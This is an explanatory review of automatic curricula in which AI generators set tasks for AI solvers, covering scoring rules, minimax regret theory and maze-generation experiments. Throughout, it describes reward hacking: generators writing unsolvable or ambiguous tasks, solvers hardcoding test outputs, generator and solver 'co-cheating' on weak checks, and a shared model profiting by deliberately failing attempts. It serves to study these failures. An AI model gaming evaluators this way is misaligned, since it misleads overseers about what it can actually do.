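# How curricula drift when learning agents set each other's tasks

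## How a learner's tasks come to depend on the learner

An automatic curriculum is a sequence of practice tasks that an algorithm picks or builds for a learning system while that system trains. Researchers use automatic curricula for simulated robots, game-playing agents and, more recently, language models that write their own mathematics and programming problems. In many of these methods, the algorithm that builds the tasks also learns, or the same model both builds and attempts them. No person then chooses each task, and the tasks late in a long run may have little in common with those at the start.

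Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent observes its situation and takes an action. Its policy, usually a neural network, assigns a probability to each possible action. After each action, the environment gives the agent a number called the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from one attempt, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. After a batch of attempts, a training step adjusts the network's weights so that actions with better-than-average returns become more likely and the others less likely. When the agent is a language model, an attempt consists of written reasoning followed by an answer, and the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

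The choice of tasks matters so much because a common training method for language models compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same task. If all of those attempts succeed, or all of them fail, none beats the average and the solver learns nothing from that task. A task's value as practice therefore depends on what the solver can already do. A problem that was informative last week may be useless today because the solver now gets it right every time.

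### Fixed tasks and endogenous ones

People usually choose the tasks a model trains on. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a well-known collection of school mathematics problems. Training draws tasks from a distribution Π and updates the policy's weights θ. Training on GSM8K changes θ but not Π. When the model produces its own tasks, Π becomes a function of θ, so each training step changes both the learner and the tasks it will get next. A task distribution that depends on the learners' own current behaviour is called endogenous.

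A task distribution can keep supplying new tasks without being endogenous. For example, a program that places walls at random can produce a new maze for every attempt, regardless of how the agent is doing. Roboticists call this domain randomization. In contrast, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes Prioritized Level Replay, in which a random process makes the game levels and a score computed from the agent's recent attempts determines which levels the agent plays again. The mix of tasks therefore depends on the learner, even though no part of the system learns to build levels.

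Researchers let tasks depend on the learner because, as Jiang points out, an agent stops learning once it has mastered a fixed set. A fixed set also cannot expose weaknesses in areas its makers left out. But progress is harder to measure when the tasks change. If average reward rises from 40% to 60% on fixed tasks, the agent has improved at those tasks, whereas the same rise on tasks that depend on the agent could also mean that the tasks got easier. Constant reward is just as ambiguous, since a generator that keeps raising the difficulty can hold a rapidly improving agent at 50% indefinitely.

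### Once round the loop

Papers name the parts of these systems differently, but three terms cover nearly all of them. The generator is the learning agent or role that produces tasks, the solver attempts them, and the evaluator assigns the reward. *CompassPlay* (2026), a paper on language models that write coding and theorem-proving tasks, describes a simple version of the loop. The generator receives some context, such as a list of past tasks, and writes a candidate task. The solver makes k attempts at it. The evaluator, which is either a program that runs Python code or the compiler of the proof language Lean, marks each attempt 0 or 1. The share of attempts marked correct is the solve rate, p. The solver's reward for each attempt is the attempt's mark. The generator's reward is based on p, and in most designs it is largest for tasks the solver solves only some of the time.

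Most systems add a task filter, a rule that decides which generated tasks enter training. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains agents on long, multi-step tasks, filters out malformed tasks and tasks whose completion can't be verified, and gives the generator zero reward for them. Without the zero reward, the filter would still keep bad tasks out of the solver's training, but the generator could go on earning reward for them and so produce more.

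Then both sides update. *Explorer-Zero* trains them in alternating phases. While the generator trains, the solver stays frozen at its latest saved version and makes eight attempts at each task, which are used only to estimate p. In the next phase the solver makes fresh attempts at the pool of tasks and learns from those. Eight attempts give a rough estimate, so the generator learns partly from luck. If p is one half and the attempts are independent, then more than a quarter of the time the solver will succeed on at most two or at least six of the eight.

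The two roles may also share one set of weights, as in the coding experiments of *CompassPlay*. The same network then writes tasks under one prompt and answers them under another, so a training step meant to improve its answers can also change the tasks it writes.

Evaluators vary widely in strength. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reserve "verifier" for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness, such as a proof checker, and use "judge" for a model that grades without one. Some systems have neither, so they let the model attempt a question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. This answer, called a pseudo-label, can be wrong when the model consistently makes the same mistake.

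### Four families of methods

Unsupervised environment design began with simulated worlds. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) start from an environment with some features left open and let an algorithm, the generator, fill them in. In their main example, a maze on a grid, the generator places the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time. The solver has to find the goal while seeing only the nearby part of the grid. A second solver, the antagonist, tries the same maze, and the generator earns more reward the further the antagonist outperforms the first solver. If the maze is impossible, both solvers fail and the generator earns nothing. The antagonist trains for the same reward as the generator, so the two cooperate even though the antagonist's task is to solve the mazes.

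In asymmetric self-play, the generator sets a task by carrying it out. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling one body. In one environment, a grid with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice might open the door, turn off the light and stop. Bob must then undo her changes or, in a version where the world resets first, reproduce the state she left. *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to a simulated robot arm. Alice moves objects around a table, and their final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. The episode ends if she has moved nothing or has knocked something off the table, which filters out those tasks. Bob starts from the same arrangement as Alice did, so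 her movements prove that the goal is reachable. Alice's policy alone determines which goals Bob will see from any given start.

Open-ended generators are meant to keep producing new worlds indefinitely. POET (2019) generates terrains for simulated two-legged walkers. It keeps a population of each and copies successful walkers from one terrain to another. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes the code for each world and for deciding when an attempt is over. A typical task might be a room of moving platforms where the agent succeeds by reaching the last one. Another model screens the candidates and keeps those that look both learnable and new. What is learnable depends on the agent, so the tasks would change as the agent learns even if the weights of the language model writing them stayed fixed.

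Self-proposing reasoners are language models that write problems for themselves. For example, a problem might ask what a short function returns for "curriculum" if it removes every second letter from a word and reverses the rest. Running the function gives the answer, "uuirc", so nobody needs to supply a solution. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses tasks of this kind. Other systems pose questions in ordinary language that no program can settle, so they rely on votes or on judging models.

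| Family | Example task | Names for the generator | Names for the solver | Usual evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised environment design | A maze layout | Adversary, teacher | Protagonist, student | The simulator's reward |
| Asymmetric self-play | A state to reach or undo | Alice | Bob | A comparison with the goal state |
| Open-ended generators | A new world written as code | Environment generator | Agent | Success rules, sometimes part of the generated code |
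| Self-proposing reasoners | A program's output | Proposer, challenger, conjecturer | Solver, reasoner, prover | A program, proof checker, vote or judging model |

### Drift and where it can lead

Drift is a lasting change in the kind of tasks generated, other than a rise in difficulty, that the designers did not choose. Designers of these systems want tasks to get harder as the solver improves, so a maze generator that moves from five walls to twenty-five is working as intended. If the same generator started putting the same dead end in every maze and kept doing so, that would be drift, whether or not the mazes were hard.

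Drift need not be harmful. A generator may start producing a type of problem that nobody thought to include, and the solver may become more capable because of it. However, Jiang notes that even a curriculum working as intended usually shifts the mix of tasks away from the one the agent will face in use. A driving agent that practises mostly on icy roads, because it has the most to learn there, may come to treat every road as icy.

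Curricula can also drift toward less variety. A score based on solve rates does not account for repetition. If the solver gets a problem right about half the time, a hundred copies with the names and numbers changed may each earn the generator nearly full reward until the solver improves. Yang and colleagues warn that self-generated tasks can also cluster in areas the model already handles well.

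Tasks may also come to affect real systems. A bad maze only wastes some computing time, but some generators write tasks for agents that operate live applications, where an attempt can have consequences outside training. ZeroGUI, one of the systems in the survey by Yang and colleagues, proposes tasks based on what an application's current screen shows. An instruction to clear out a folder is an ordinary exercise in a disposable copy of a computer, but it could destroy someone's files on a machine they use.

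The last way a curriculum can drift is toward evaluator exploitation, which means earning reward through a flaw in how tasks or answers are scored, without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The model doesn't have to intend this, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common whether the reward came from a scoring flaw or a real success. Evaluator exploitation takes three forms, which call for different remedies.

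The generator can exploit the score its tasks receive. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) describes generators that write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks to create artificial difficulty. Suppose the reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. A question with two reasonable readings, only one of which the evaluator accepts, could earn close to the highest reward while teaching the solver little more than which reading is accepted.

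The solver can exploit the answer check. If the evaluator runs a program on three test inputs, a program that stores the three expected outputs will pass. This also happens with fixed tasks, but designers can then repair a known set of tests. With endogenous tasks, each new task may come with new tests, possibly written by the generator.

The generator and solver can also both settle on tasks where the check is weak. *False Frontiers* (2026), which examines agents that answer questions by searching documents, calls this "co-cheating", though neither role has to outwit the other for it to happen. The generator reads a document and writes a question with a pseudo-label. If it misreads a date, the solver can train on the wrong answer and learn the same misreading. The two then agree, which removes the disagreement that might have exposed the mistake. Because the evaluator measures agreement,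 the error counts as a success and helps decide what the generator writes next.

A stronger evaluator helps with some of this. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) treats the lack of a reliable reward as a central obstacle for self-proposing models and uses formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets a precise specification. This should stop a solver from passing with a program that violates the specification. Verification cannot show that the specification was worth meeting or that it expresses what its author intended, so the score for tasks needs a separate safeguard.

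### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence of drift is a change in the content of the tasks. Researchers can save the generated tasks throughout a run and compare early ones with late ones on their similarity to one another, their distance from the starting examples, the spread of their solve rates, and the share the filter rejects. Yang and colleagues recommend measures like these. Difficulty has to be accounted for separately, because harder tasks often look different too. A longer proof uses more steps and more varied vocabulary even when the generator is working as planned.

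A gap between reward and true accuracy points to exploitation. To find it, researchers need to check the generated tasks with something that wasn't used in training, such as a person, a stricter program or a set of known answers. They need to check both the questions and the solver's answers, because re-marking only the answers can miss a generator whose questions make no sense, and inspecting only the questions can miss a solver that games the tests.

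The last sign is a lack of progress on outside tests, meaning tasks that people set aside beforehand and that never enter the loop. If the reward inside the loop keeps climbing while outside scores stay flat or fall, something has gone wrong, but the scores alone do not identify the cause. The solver may be exploiting the evaluator, the tasks may have become too narrow, the tasks may be sound but irrelevant to the test, or the model may have reached the limit of what it can learn at its size. To tell these apart, researchers can freeze one part of the loop and rerun the rest. If outside scores recover when an earlier version of the generator supplies the tasks, the change in tasks is the likely cause. If they stay flat, the cause is more likely the solver or the evaluator.

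## What theory says a generator will choose

Training favours whatever earns reward, so part of a generator's drift can be predicted before any experiment by writing the score as a formula and finding where it peaks. Most of the formulas in use depend only on the solve rate p, so simple algebra is often enough. Predicting what happens when the generator and the solver keep adapting to each other is harder, and the theorems about that rest on assumptions that real training runs rarely meet.

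### Scoring rules and the tasks they favour

The simplest rule gives the generator 1 point when the solver fails and 0 when it succeeds. The generator's expected score is then 1 − p, where p is the solver's probability of success. Impossible tasks (p = 0) score highest, and they are usually easy to make. A maze generator can make one by walling off the goal, which Dennis and colleagues observed under this rule.

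Regret avoids the problem by comparing the solver with the best that any policy could do. For a solver with policy π on a task θ,

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ),

where U is the expected return and π′ ranges over all possible policies. An impossible task has zero regret because even the best policy fails. A mastered task also has zero regret, since no policy can improve on the solver.

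If every solvable task allows a perfect return of 1, regret on those tasks is 1 − p. The generator then does best with solvable tasks that the solver always fails, however hard they are. Dennis and colleagues point out that a bonus for speed makes easier tasks more attractive to the generator. Suppose reaching the goal quickly in a short maze earns 0.95, reaching it in a long maze earns 0.60, and the solver fails at both, earning 0. Regret is then 0.95 for the short maze and 0.60 for the long one, so the generator gains most from the easiest maze that the solver still can't finish.

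The best possible return on a newly generated task is unknown, so designers have to estimate it. PAIRED, the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues built around their antagonist, takes the antagonist's best result from several attempts and subtracts the solver's average. Luck can inflate this difference. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and the antagonist and solver are equally good, each succeeding with probability p on any attempt. The chance that at least one of the antagonist's n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected difference is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p. With two or more attempts, that is above zero for any task the solver sometimes but not always completes, even though the antagonist is no better.

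A learnability score such as p(1 − p) measures how much the solver's own results vary, without comparing them with a better player's. If a success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and the solver succeeds on a share p of its attempts, the average reward is p. Each success is then 1 − p above the average and each failure is p below it. The average squared deviation is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The score is zero when every attempt earns the same reward and largest, at 0.25, when half of them succeed.

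*Absolute Zero* uses a lopsided version. The model makes eight attempts at each proposed task. If all of them succeed or all fail, the generator gets 0, and otherwise it gets 1 minus the share that succeeded. The paper describes tasks of moderate difficulty as the best rewarded, but the formula gives the most to a task that the solver gets right exactly once in eight. Averaged over the luck of the attempts, the score is

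(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸,

where the last term is the chance that all eight fail and the generator gets nothing. This peaks at a solve rate of about 0.26. More attempts would move the peak towards harder tasks, to about 0.06 with 64 attempts, because a rare success becomes less likely to go unseen. The expression is also identical to PAIRED's estimate when the antagonist makes eight attempts and has no advantage over the solver. Two methods that look quite different can therefore reward the same tasks.

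Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train one copy of a language model to write mathematics problems and another to solve them, with no program to check the answers. The pseudo-label comes from ten attempts at each problem. The generator's score is

1 − 2|p̂ − 1/2|,

where p̂ is the share of answers that match the pseudo-label. Plotted against p̂, this is a tent with its top at one half. But p̂ measures agreement, and agreement can differ from the true solve rate. If the solver splits evenly between two wrong answers, its solve rate is 0 and the generator gets full marks.

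R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for repetition. It groups the questions in a batch by how much wording they share, and each question loses an amount equal to its group's share of the batch. If 32 of 128 questions resemble one another, each of the 32 loses 0.25. The penalty applies only to repetition within a batch, so a generator that writes the same varied set of questions in every batch isn't penalized for repeating it.

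### A high-scoring task that teaches nothing

The table below is an illustration with five invented tasks. The regret column assumes that a perfect policy would always succeed at the last three.

| Task | Solve rate p | Solver failure, 1 − p | Regret | Learnability, p(1 − p) | Expected *Absolute Zero* score | Can the solver learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
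| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.47 | Yes |
| Guessing among four outputs | 0.25, permanently | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 | No |

An example of the guessing task is a program that takes a large number, squares it, adds one and keeps the remainder after division by a big prime. It repeats these steps a thousand times, then returns the final number's remainder after division by four, which is always 0, 1, 2 or 3. A language model that cannot carry out a thousand such steps in its written reasoning can only guess, and will be right about a quarter of the time. Training reinforces the lucky guesses, but this does not help the model with the next number.

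The program would pass the filter in *Absolute Zero*, which runs each program twice and checks that the outputs match. The filter also bans certain Python modules, including those for random numbers and hashing, but ordinary arithmetic can scramble a number without them. The task's expected score of 0.65 is very close to the maximum for any task, and well above the scores of the two tasks that would teach the solver something.

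The other scores do not reliably screen this task out either. It scores higher than the medium task on regret and higher than the hard one on p(1 − p). Under the R-Zero rule it would average about 0.80, compared with 0.75 for a question with two equally likely answers, one of them right. Huang and colleagues also filter tasks, keeping a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers agree. Ten guesses among four options always include at least three that match, and more than seven match less than 0.2% of the time, so this task would nearly always pass.

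The algebra shows only that the reward is available. A generator would have to produce such programs by chance before training could make them common. Still, the example shows that what designers measure can differ from what they want to reward. *Absolute Zero* defines the ideal reward as the improvement expected from training on a task, then uses the solve rate as a stand-in. Rewarding measured improvement would give the guessing task nothing, but it would take a separate training run for each candidate task.

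Huang and colleagues support their choice with a lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the solver's current policy and the optimal one. The bound is p̂(1 − p̂)/(2β²), where β controls how varied the answers stay during training. It is largest when p̂ is one half, so such tasks guarantee the most room for improvement, but they do not guarantee that training will close the gap. In the guessing task, for example, a better policy would do the arithmetic, but the solver cannot reach it. The bound also treats p̂ as the chance of being correct, which a majority vote does not measure.

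### What minimax regret guarantees

So far the solver has stood still. In training it changes too, and the best-known result about where the pair ends up comes from Dennis and colleagues. It concerns a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. If PAIRED reaches an equilibrium of the right kind, the solver's policy is one that achieves

min over π of max over θ of regret(π, θ).

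The policy minimizes its worst shortfall across all the tasks the generator could have set. This is called minimax regret, an old rule for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown.

A small example from the paper shows why minimax regret is better than maximizing the lowest return. One policy earns 0 on both of two tasks. Another earns 100 on the first task and −1 on the second. Maximizing the lowest return selects the first policy, even though its regret on the first task is 100. Minimax regret selects the second policy, because its return is always at most 1 below the best available. Dennis and colleagues prove more generally that if successes and failures earn clearly separated returns, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimax regret selects such a policy.

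The proof of the equilibrium result treats the antagonist and the generator, which share a reward, as one player. The solver loses whatever that player gains, so this is a two-player zero-sum game, and the result follows from a classic theorem about such games.

The theorem assumes that the generator and antagonist are jointly doing the best they can against the solver, which requires the antagonist to play the chosen task as well as anyone could. A Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition that can hold even when no agent has learned anything. For example, if a generator builds an impossible maze for two equally weak solvers, neither solver can gain by changing its policy, because no policy solves the maze. The generator cannot gain by changing the maze, because the two solvers would do equally well in any other. This equilibrium fails the joint condition because the generator and antagonist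 could gain by acting together, with the generator building a solvable maze and the antagonist learning to solve it. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the solver does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, which guarantees little if the antagonist is poor.

The theorem also applies only if the players reach equilibrium, and the paper acknowledges that training several learners at once may never converge. Before equilibrium, the theorem does not restrict which tasks the generator produces, so the tasks could repeat in cycles.

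Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed task space. In the maze experiments, designers chose the grid and the kinds of object, and the generator only arranged the objects. A language model that can write any program has no comparable limit, so the worst case over all those programs may be a task nobody would want a solver to prepare for.

### When high regret cannot fall

A curriculum can stall even if every assumption holds. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the end of the left arm in one and the right arm in the other, and the agent cannot tell which maze it is in. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. A policy made for one maze would earn 1 there, but a single agent facing both can do no better than pick an arm at random and average 0. Its regret is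 therefore 1 in each maze, and more training cannot reduce it.

If the generator can also produce ordinary mazes, in which reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, regret in those mazes can never exceed 0.9. A generator that maximises regret will therefore end up producing only the two T-mazes, each half the time, even though the ordinary mazes are the only ones the solver can still learn from. The solver could fail every ordinary maze and still satisfy minimax regret, because its highest regret is in the T-mazes.

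Switching to learnability would not help. An agent that guesses between the two arms of a T-maze succeeds half the time however long it trains, so the maze earns the highest possible p(1 − p). The T-maze resembles the scrambling program from the table, except that the solver lacks information rather than the ability to compute.

Beukman and colleagues propose playing the regret game in rounds. Once the first round has settled, they freeze the solver's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the tasks chosen so far. A new generator then looks for the highest regret among the remaining tasks, and the solver learns what to do in situations it has not met. They prove that each round leaves regret on the earlier tasks unchanged and never increases the largest regret among the rest. In the example, the solver trains on the ordinary mazes in the second round. The full procedure continues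 until the generators have together sampled every task, which they call infeasible in practice. The method also helps only if the solver can tell the new tasks from the old ones.

### Curricula that mislead the solver about hidden facts

A skewed mix of tasks, like the driving agent's icy roads, can leave an agent with a worse policy when the agent has to guess at something it cannot see. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) show how this can happen in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* and call the skew curriculum-induced covariate shift.

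A hypothetical delivery robot must choose between two closed doors. In the building where it will work, the parcel belongs behind the left door 90% of the time, so always going left would succeed on 90% of deliveries. But a generator rewarded for regret will produce more cases where the parcel belongs on the right, because a robot that always goes left fails on those. If the robot switches to the right, the generator switches back. At equilibrium, half the parcels belong behind each door and the robot chooses at random, which succeeds on only 50% of deliveries in the real building.

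Minimax regret favors the robot that chooses at random, because its worst-case success rate is 50%, while the one that always goes left fails completely if every parcel belongs on the right. But the designers knew the real frequencies, and the curriculum discarded them. In later work, Jiang reports that this effect severely degraded agents' performance in grid-like and continuous control tasks.

Designers could draw the hidden facts from their real distribution and let the generator vary only what the solver can see. Jiang and colleagues note that this avoids the bias but defeats the purpose of the curriculum. Their own method keeps the curriculum and corrects the solver's training instead, and they prove that it preserves the best policy for the real distribution. This works when there is a real distribution to correct towards, but for a model that writes its own reasoning problems, it is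 unclear what the true frequency of each kind of problem would be.

### Incentives to change one's own inputs

A learner that affects its future tasks can raise its reward by getting better at the tasks or by bringing about easier ones. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learning systems do the second. The paper calls an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed if the training method would, with enough capacity and experience, teach that behaviour more often than chance, and it is pursued if the learner does it. An incentive can be present for years and stay hidden because the training method uses only immediate rewards.

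One of their tests is a repeated game in which an agent either cooperates or defects. Defecting raises the current round's reward by half a point but lowers the next round's reward by one point. Cooperating therefore represents the unwanted behavior in this test, an agent shaping its own future inputs. Training counts only the current round's reward, so the agent should learn to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

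The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large populations now often learned to cooperate, even though the reward had not changed. Cooperating led to better later rounds for an agent, so the copying step favoured agents that cooperated. Population-based training also made a simulated news recommender more accurate, but users' interests changed faster and further as a result.

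Task generators fit the pattern Krueger and colleagues describe, though their work did not study them. The tasks a generator sets now change the solver, which affects the generator's later reward. A training step that credits each task only with its own score does not reward the generator for this effect. But a research team that runs ten versions of the loop and keeps the one with the highest reward does select for it, because each run's reward reflects everything the generator did to its solver during the run. Choosing between runs by their scores on outside tests would remove most of that selection pressure.

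Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent inherited the effects of its actions. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels in the simple tests but did not work well in the recommender. The equivalent for a curriculum would be to rotate generators among solvers.

### When the two roles compete and when they collude

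If a rule rewards the generator when the solver fails, the two are opponents. Under the learnability score p(1 − p), their relationship depends on difficulty. When p is below one half, a rise in p benefits both, because the solver gets more answers right and the generator's score goes up. Above one half, a rise in p still benefits the solver but lowers the generator's score. For the expected *Absolute Zero* score, this change happens at p = 0.26.

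A single set of weights for both roles complicates this, because one network then stands to gain from both rewards. *Absolute Zero* writes its overall objective as the generator's reward plus λ times the solver's, where λ sets the balance. With λ = 1 and eight attempts, the expected sum is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸ + p = 1 − (1 − p)⁸,

which rises all the way to p = 1. A model that fully optimised this sum would write trivial problems and solve them all. With λ = 0.5 the best result is stranger. A model capable of solving every task would earn a total of 0.50 by doing so, but about 0.79 by deliberately failing two attempts in three.

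The actual training method does not push directly towards either outcome. Each written task receives only the generator's reward, and each answer only the solver's. The method compares responses only with others from the same role and task type. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to collude is present but hidden. Selecting among saved models by their total reward could reveal it.

Sharing weights can also hurt training without any such incentive. When Huang and colleagues merged R-Zero's two models into one, its mathematics score peaked after the first round of training, while the score with separate models peaked after the third. The merged model's pseudo-labels were also less accurate from the start. They suspect the merged model is overconfident because the same misconceptions affect both the questions it writes and the answers it gives.

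Researchers in coevolution, which trains programs by having them compete against each other, encountered collusion decades ago. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) started with a neural network whose roughly 4,000 weights were all zero. They made a slightly altered copy, had the two play backgammon, and changed the network's weights if the copy won. Repeating this produced a competitive player without any of the usual learning algorithms, though how close it came to the best backgammon program of the time was disputed.

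Pollack and Blair look to the game itself to explain why so crude a method worked here when researchers had given up on it elsewhere. They describe self-training as a "meta-game" in which the players can settle into poor equilibria, and they argue that the dynamics of backgammon prevent this. Dice probably help, because they keep putting the players in positions that neither would have chosen. In a game without chance, two players could forever repeat a line of play that suits them both.

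Ficici and Pollack, in the same period, called such poor equilibria mediocre stable states. The learners do well enough against each other that nothing pushes them to change, and neither improves. Examples include the two weak solvers with their impossible maze, and a teacher who sets easy exams for a student who passes them, if both earn praise for good marks. Competition alone does not prevent this, since two opponents can trade wins indefinitely with the same few tricks. Backgammon suggests that a source of variety that neither learner controls can provide some protection.

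### A graph of theorems

Most of these results describe how a curriculum can fail. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) instead ask when a curriculum can keep expanding what a solver knows. In their model, the generator and solver cooperate. The generator writes new theorems, the solver proves them, and a checker accepts only correct proofs.

In this model, all theorems are points in an infinite graph. A line joins two theorems if every solver of the kind in question has a similar chance of proving both, meaning that its two success rates differ by at most half of a fixed threshold s. Training starts from a set of theorems with known proofs and is assumed to work well enough that the solver then proves all but a small share ε of its training theorems with a success rate of at least s.

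In each round, the generator takes a theorem the solver has trained on and moves to a random neighbour. If the solver's success rate on the original was at least s, its rate on the neighbour is at least s/2, so it should find a proof in a reasonable number of attempts. Theorems it still fails to prove are discarded. The rest, with their new proofs, become the training set for the next round.

The number of theorems the solver can prove then grows exponentially, provided the graph is well connected. For any finite group of theorems, the lines leading out of the group must make up at least a fixed fraction, 1/κ, of all the line-ends in it. An endless tree in which every theorem has four neighbours meets the condition with κ = 2. An endless chain does not, because even a stretch of a million theorems has only two ways out. The guaranteed minimum is multiplied each round by

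((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))².

On the tree, with training that misses 5% of theorems, this comes to about 1.18, or a 27-fold increase over twenty rounds.

Whether real mathematics looks more like the tree or the chain is an open question. It is hard to settle because the definition of a line refers to every solver in a class. The paper's worked example, a family of problems about finding exponents, forms a closed loop and so fails the condition for exponential growth.

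The number of proved theorems can also grow exponentially with very little variety. The solver might prove ever more elaborate sums, each a small step from the last. Chen and Li note that generators in existing systems have had this problem, writing longer and more contrived statements instead of deeper ones. They therefore propose counting every theorem within a few steps of something the solver can prove. Six known theorems crowded into one corner of the graph have fewer such neighbours than six spread over two regions. Their improved generator weights its next moves so that random steps from the new theorems would spread as widely as possible. It estimates this spread from a learned map that places related theorems close together.

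The generator in the growth theorem moves at random by a fixed rule. It does not learn or earn a reward, so it has no score to exploit. The tasks still depend on the solver, because the solver's success determines which theorems stay in training. The result therefore shows that a curriculum can expand without a trained generator, given a sound checker and a well-connected subject, but not that a trained generator would explore as widely as the random one.

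### Imperfect evaluators and tasks with lasting effects

Apart from the R-Zero score, all of this assumes that a mark of 1 means the solver did the task. If the evaluator also accepts a share b of wrong answers, the recorded solve rate is p + b(1 − p), and the generator's reward depends on that rate. For an impossible task, p is 0, so the recorded rate is b. If the evaluator accepts half of all wrong answers to some kind of question, an unanswerable question of that kind therefore earns the maximum reward under p(1 − p).

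Regret is vulnerable in a different way, because it depends on the evaluator's scores. If an antagonist discovers a trick that earns full marks without doing the task, the solver's measured regret on that task jumps. The generator then produces more tasks where the trick works, and the solver reduces its regret by learning the trick. The minimax theorem still holds, but it now guarantees a solver that gets high marks from a faulty evaluator.

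The theory also assumes that every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the task. This is easy to arrange in a maze, but on a live computer, the first attempt at "clear out this folder" may succeed and leave the next seven with nothing to clear. The eight attempts then don't give a single solve rate, because they were not attempts at the same task.

The formulas also leave out any damage done by an attempt. A task where attempts wipe someone's files half the time and succeed the other half scores the same as a harmless puzzle with the same solve rate. A designer could subtract a penalty for damage, but an evaluator would have to recognise the damage, and the generator would still receive full reward for harmful tasks when the evaluator missed the harm.

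## Experiments with generated mazes and game levels

The minimax regret theorem treats regret as a known number, but in practice researchers have to estimate it. Three methods from 2020 to 2022, called PAIRED, Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL, shaped how the field does this. Later experiments found that the estimates behind the last two often favour levels the solver has already mastered, and newer methods choose levels by other scores. (A level is one particular arrangement of a maze or game.)

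### How the 2020–2022 methods make and choose levels

PAIRED (2020) trains its generator by reinforcement learning and rewards it for the gap between the antagonist's return and the solver's. The generator places dozens of objects but receives a single reward for the finished maze, so it gets little information about which placements helped. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues call the difficulty of training such a generator the "Achilles' heel" of these methods.

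The antagonist also limits which levels the generator can find. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) added a key and a locked door to the usual maze. In a few levels, the door blocks the only route to the goal. The antagonist trains on the same levels as the solver, so at first neither can use a key and both fail. The gap between their scores is zero, so the generator gets no reward for making levels that need the key. Solvers trained this way did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key.

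Prioritized Level Replay (2021) uses a random process instead of a trained generator to build levels. The solver attempts each level, and a formula scores the level by estimating the solver's regret. The highest-scoring levels go into a store of a few thousand. The solver then trains on levels drawn from the store, more often on those with high scores and those it has not played for a while. In a later version, the solver learns only from these replayed levels, and its attempts at new random levels are used only to score them.

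Parker-Holder and colleagues' ACCEL (2022) adds level editing. In their maze experiments, it starts with empty rooms. After the solver trains on a stored level, a program makes a few random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the goal, and stores the edited level if its estimated regret is high. This relies on small edits changing regret only slightly, so that edited versions of a high-regret level often have high regret too. Over training, ACCEL's mazes developed more walls and longer solutions than those of the other methods. After about 350 million steps, its solvers completed nearly all of the test mazes, compared with under 80% for Prioritized Level Replay (both figures average the middle half of the results).

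A flaw in the score can distort the curriculum in both of these methods, because the score determines which levels stay in the store. However, neither method has a generator that could learn to exploit the flaw.

### Estimating regret without a second solver

Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL take their estimates from the solver's value network, which is trained alongside the policy to predict the solver's future return from its current observation.

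One estimate, called positive value loss, measures how far results exceed the prediction. The prediction error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where r is the reward, V is the network's prediction and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Adding up these errors from step t to the end of the attempt gives, roughly, the return the solver actually collected from there minus the return the network predicted. (The full formula gives less weight to later errors.) Positive value loss replaces any negative total with zero and averages over all the steps.

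The other estimate, called maximum Monte Carlo, takes the best return the solver has achieved on the level, subtracts the network's prediction at each step, and averages the differences.

Either estimate can mislead when the solver sees only the few squares around it. Suppose three mazes look identical from the starting square, and a perfect policy would earn 0.90 in each. The solver always completes the first, completes the second half the time and never completes the third. If it meets all three equally often, the network's best prediction at the starting square is the average return, 0.45, for each maze. The table below shows the resulting scores at that square, ignoring discounting.

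| Maze | True regret | Positive value loss | Best return minus prediction | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
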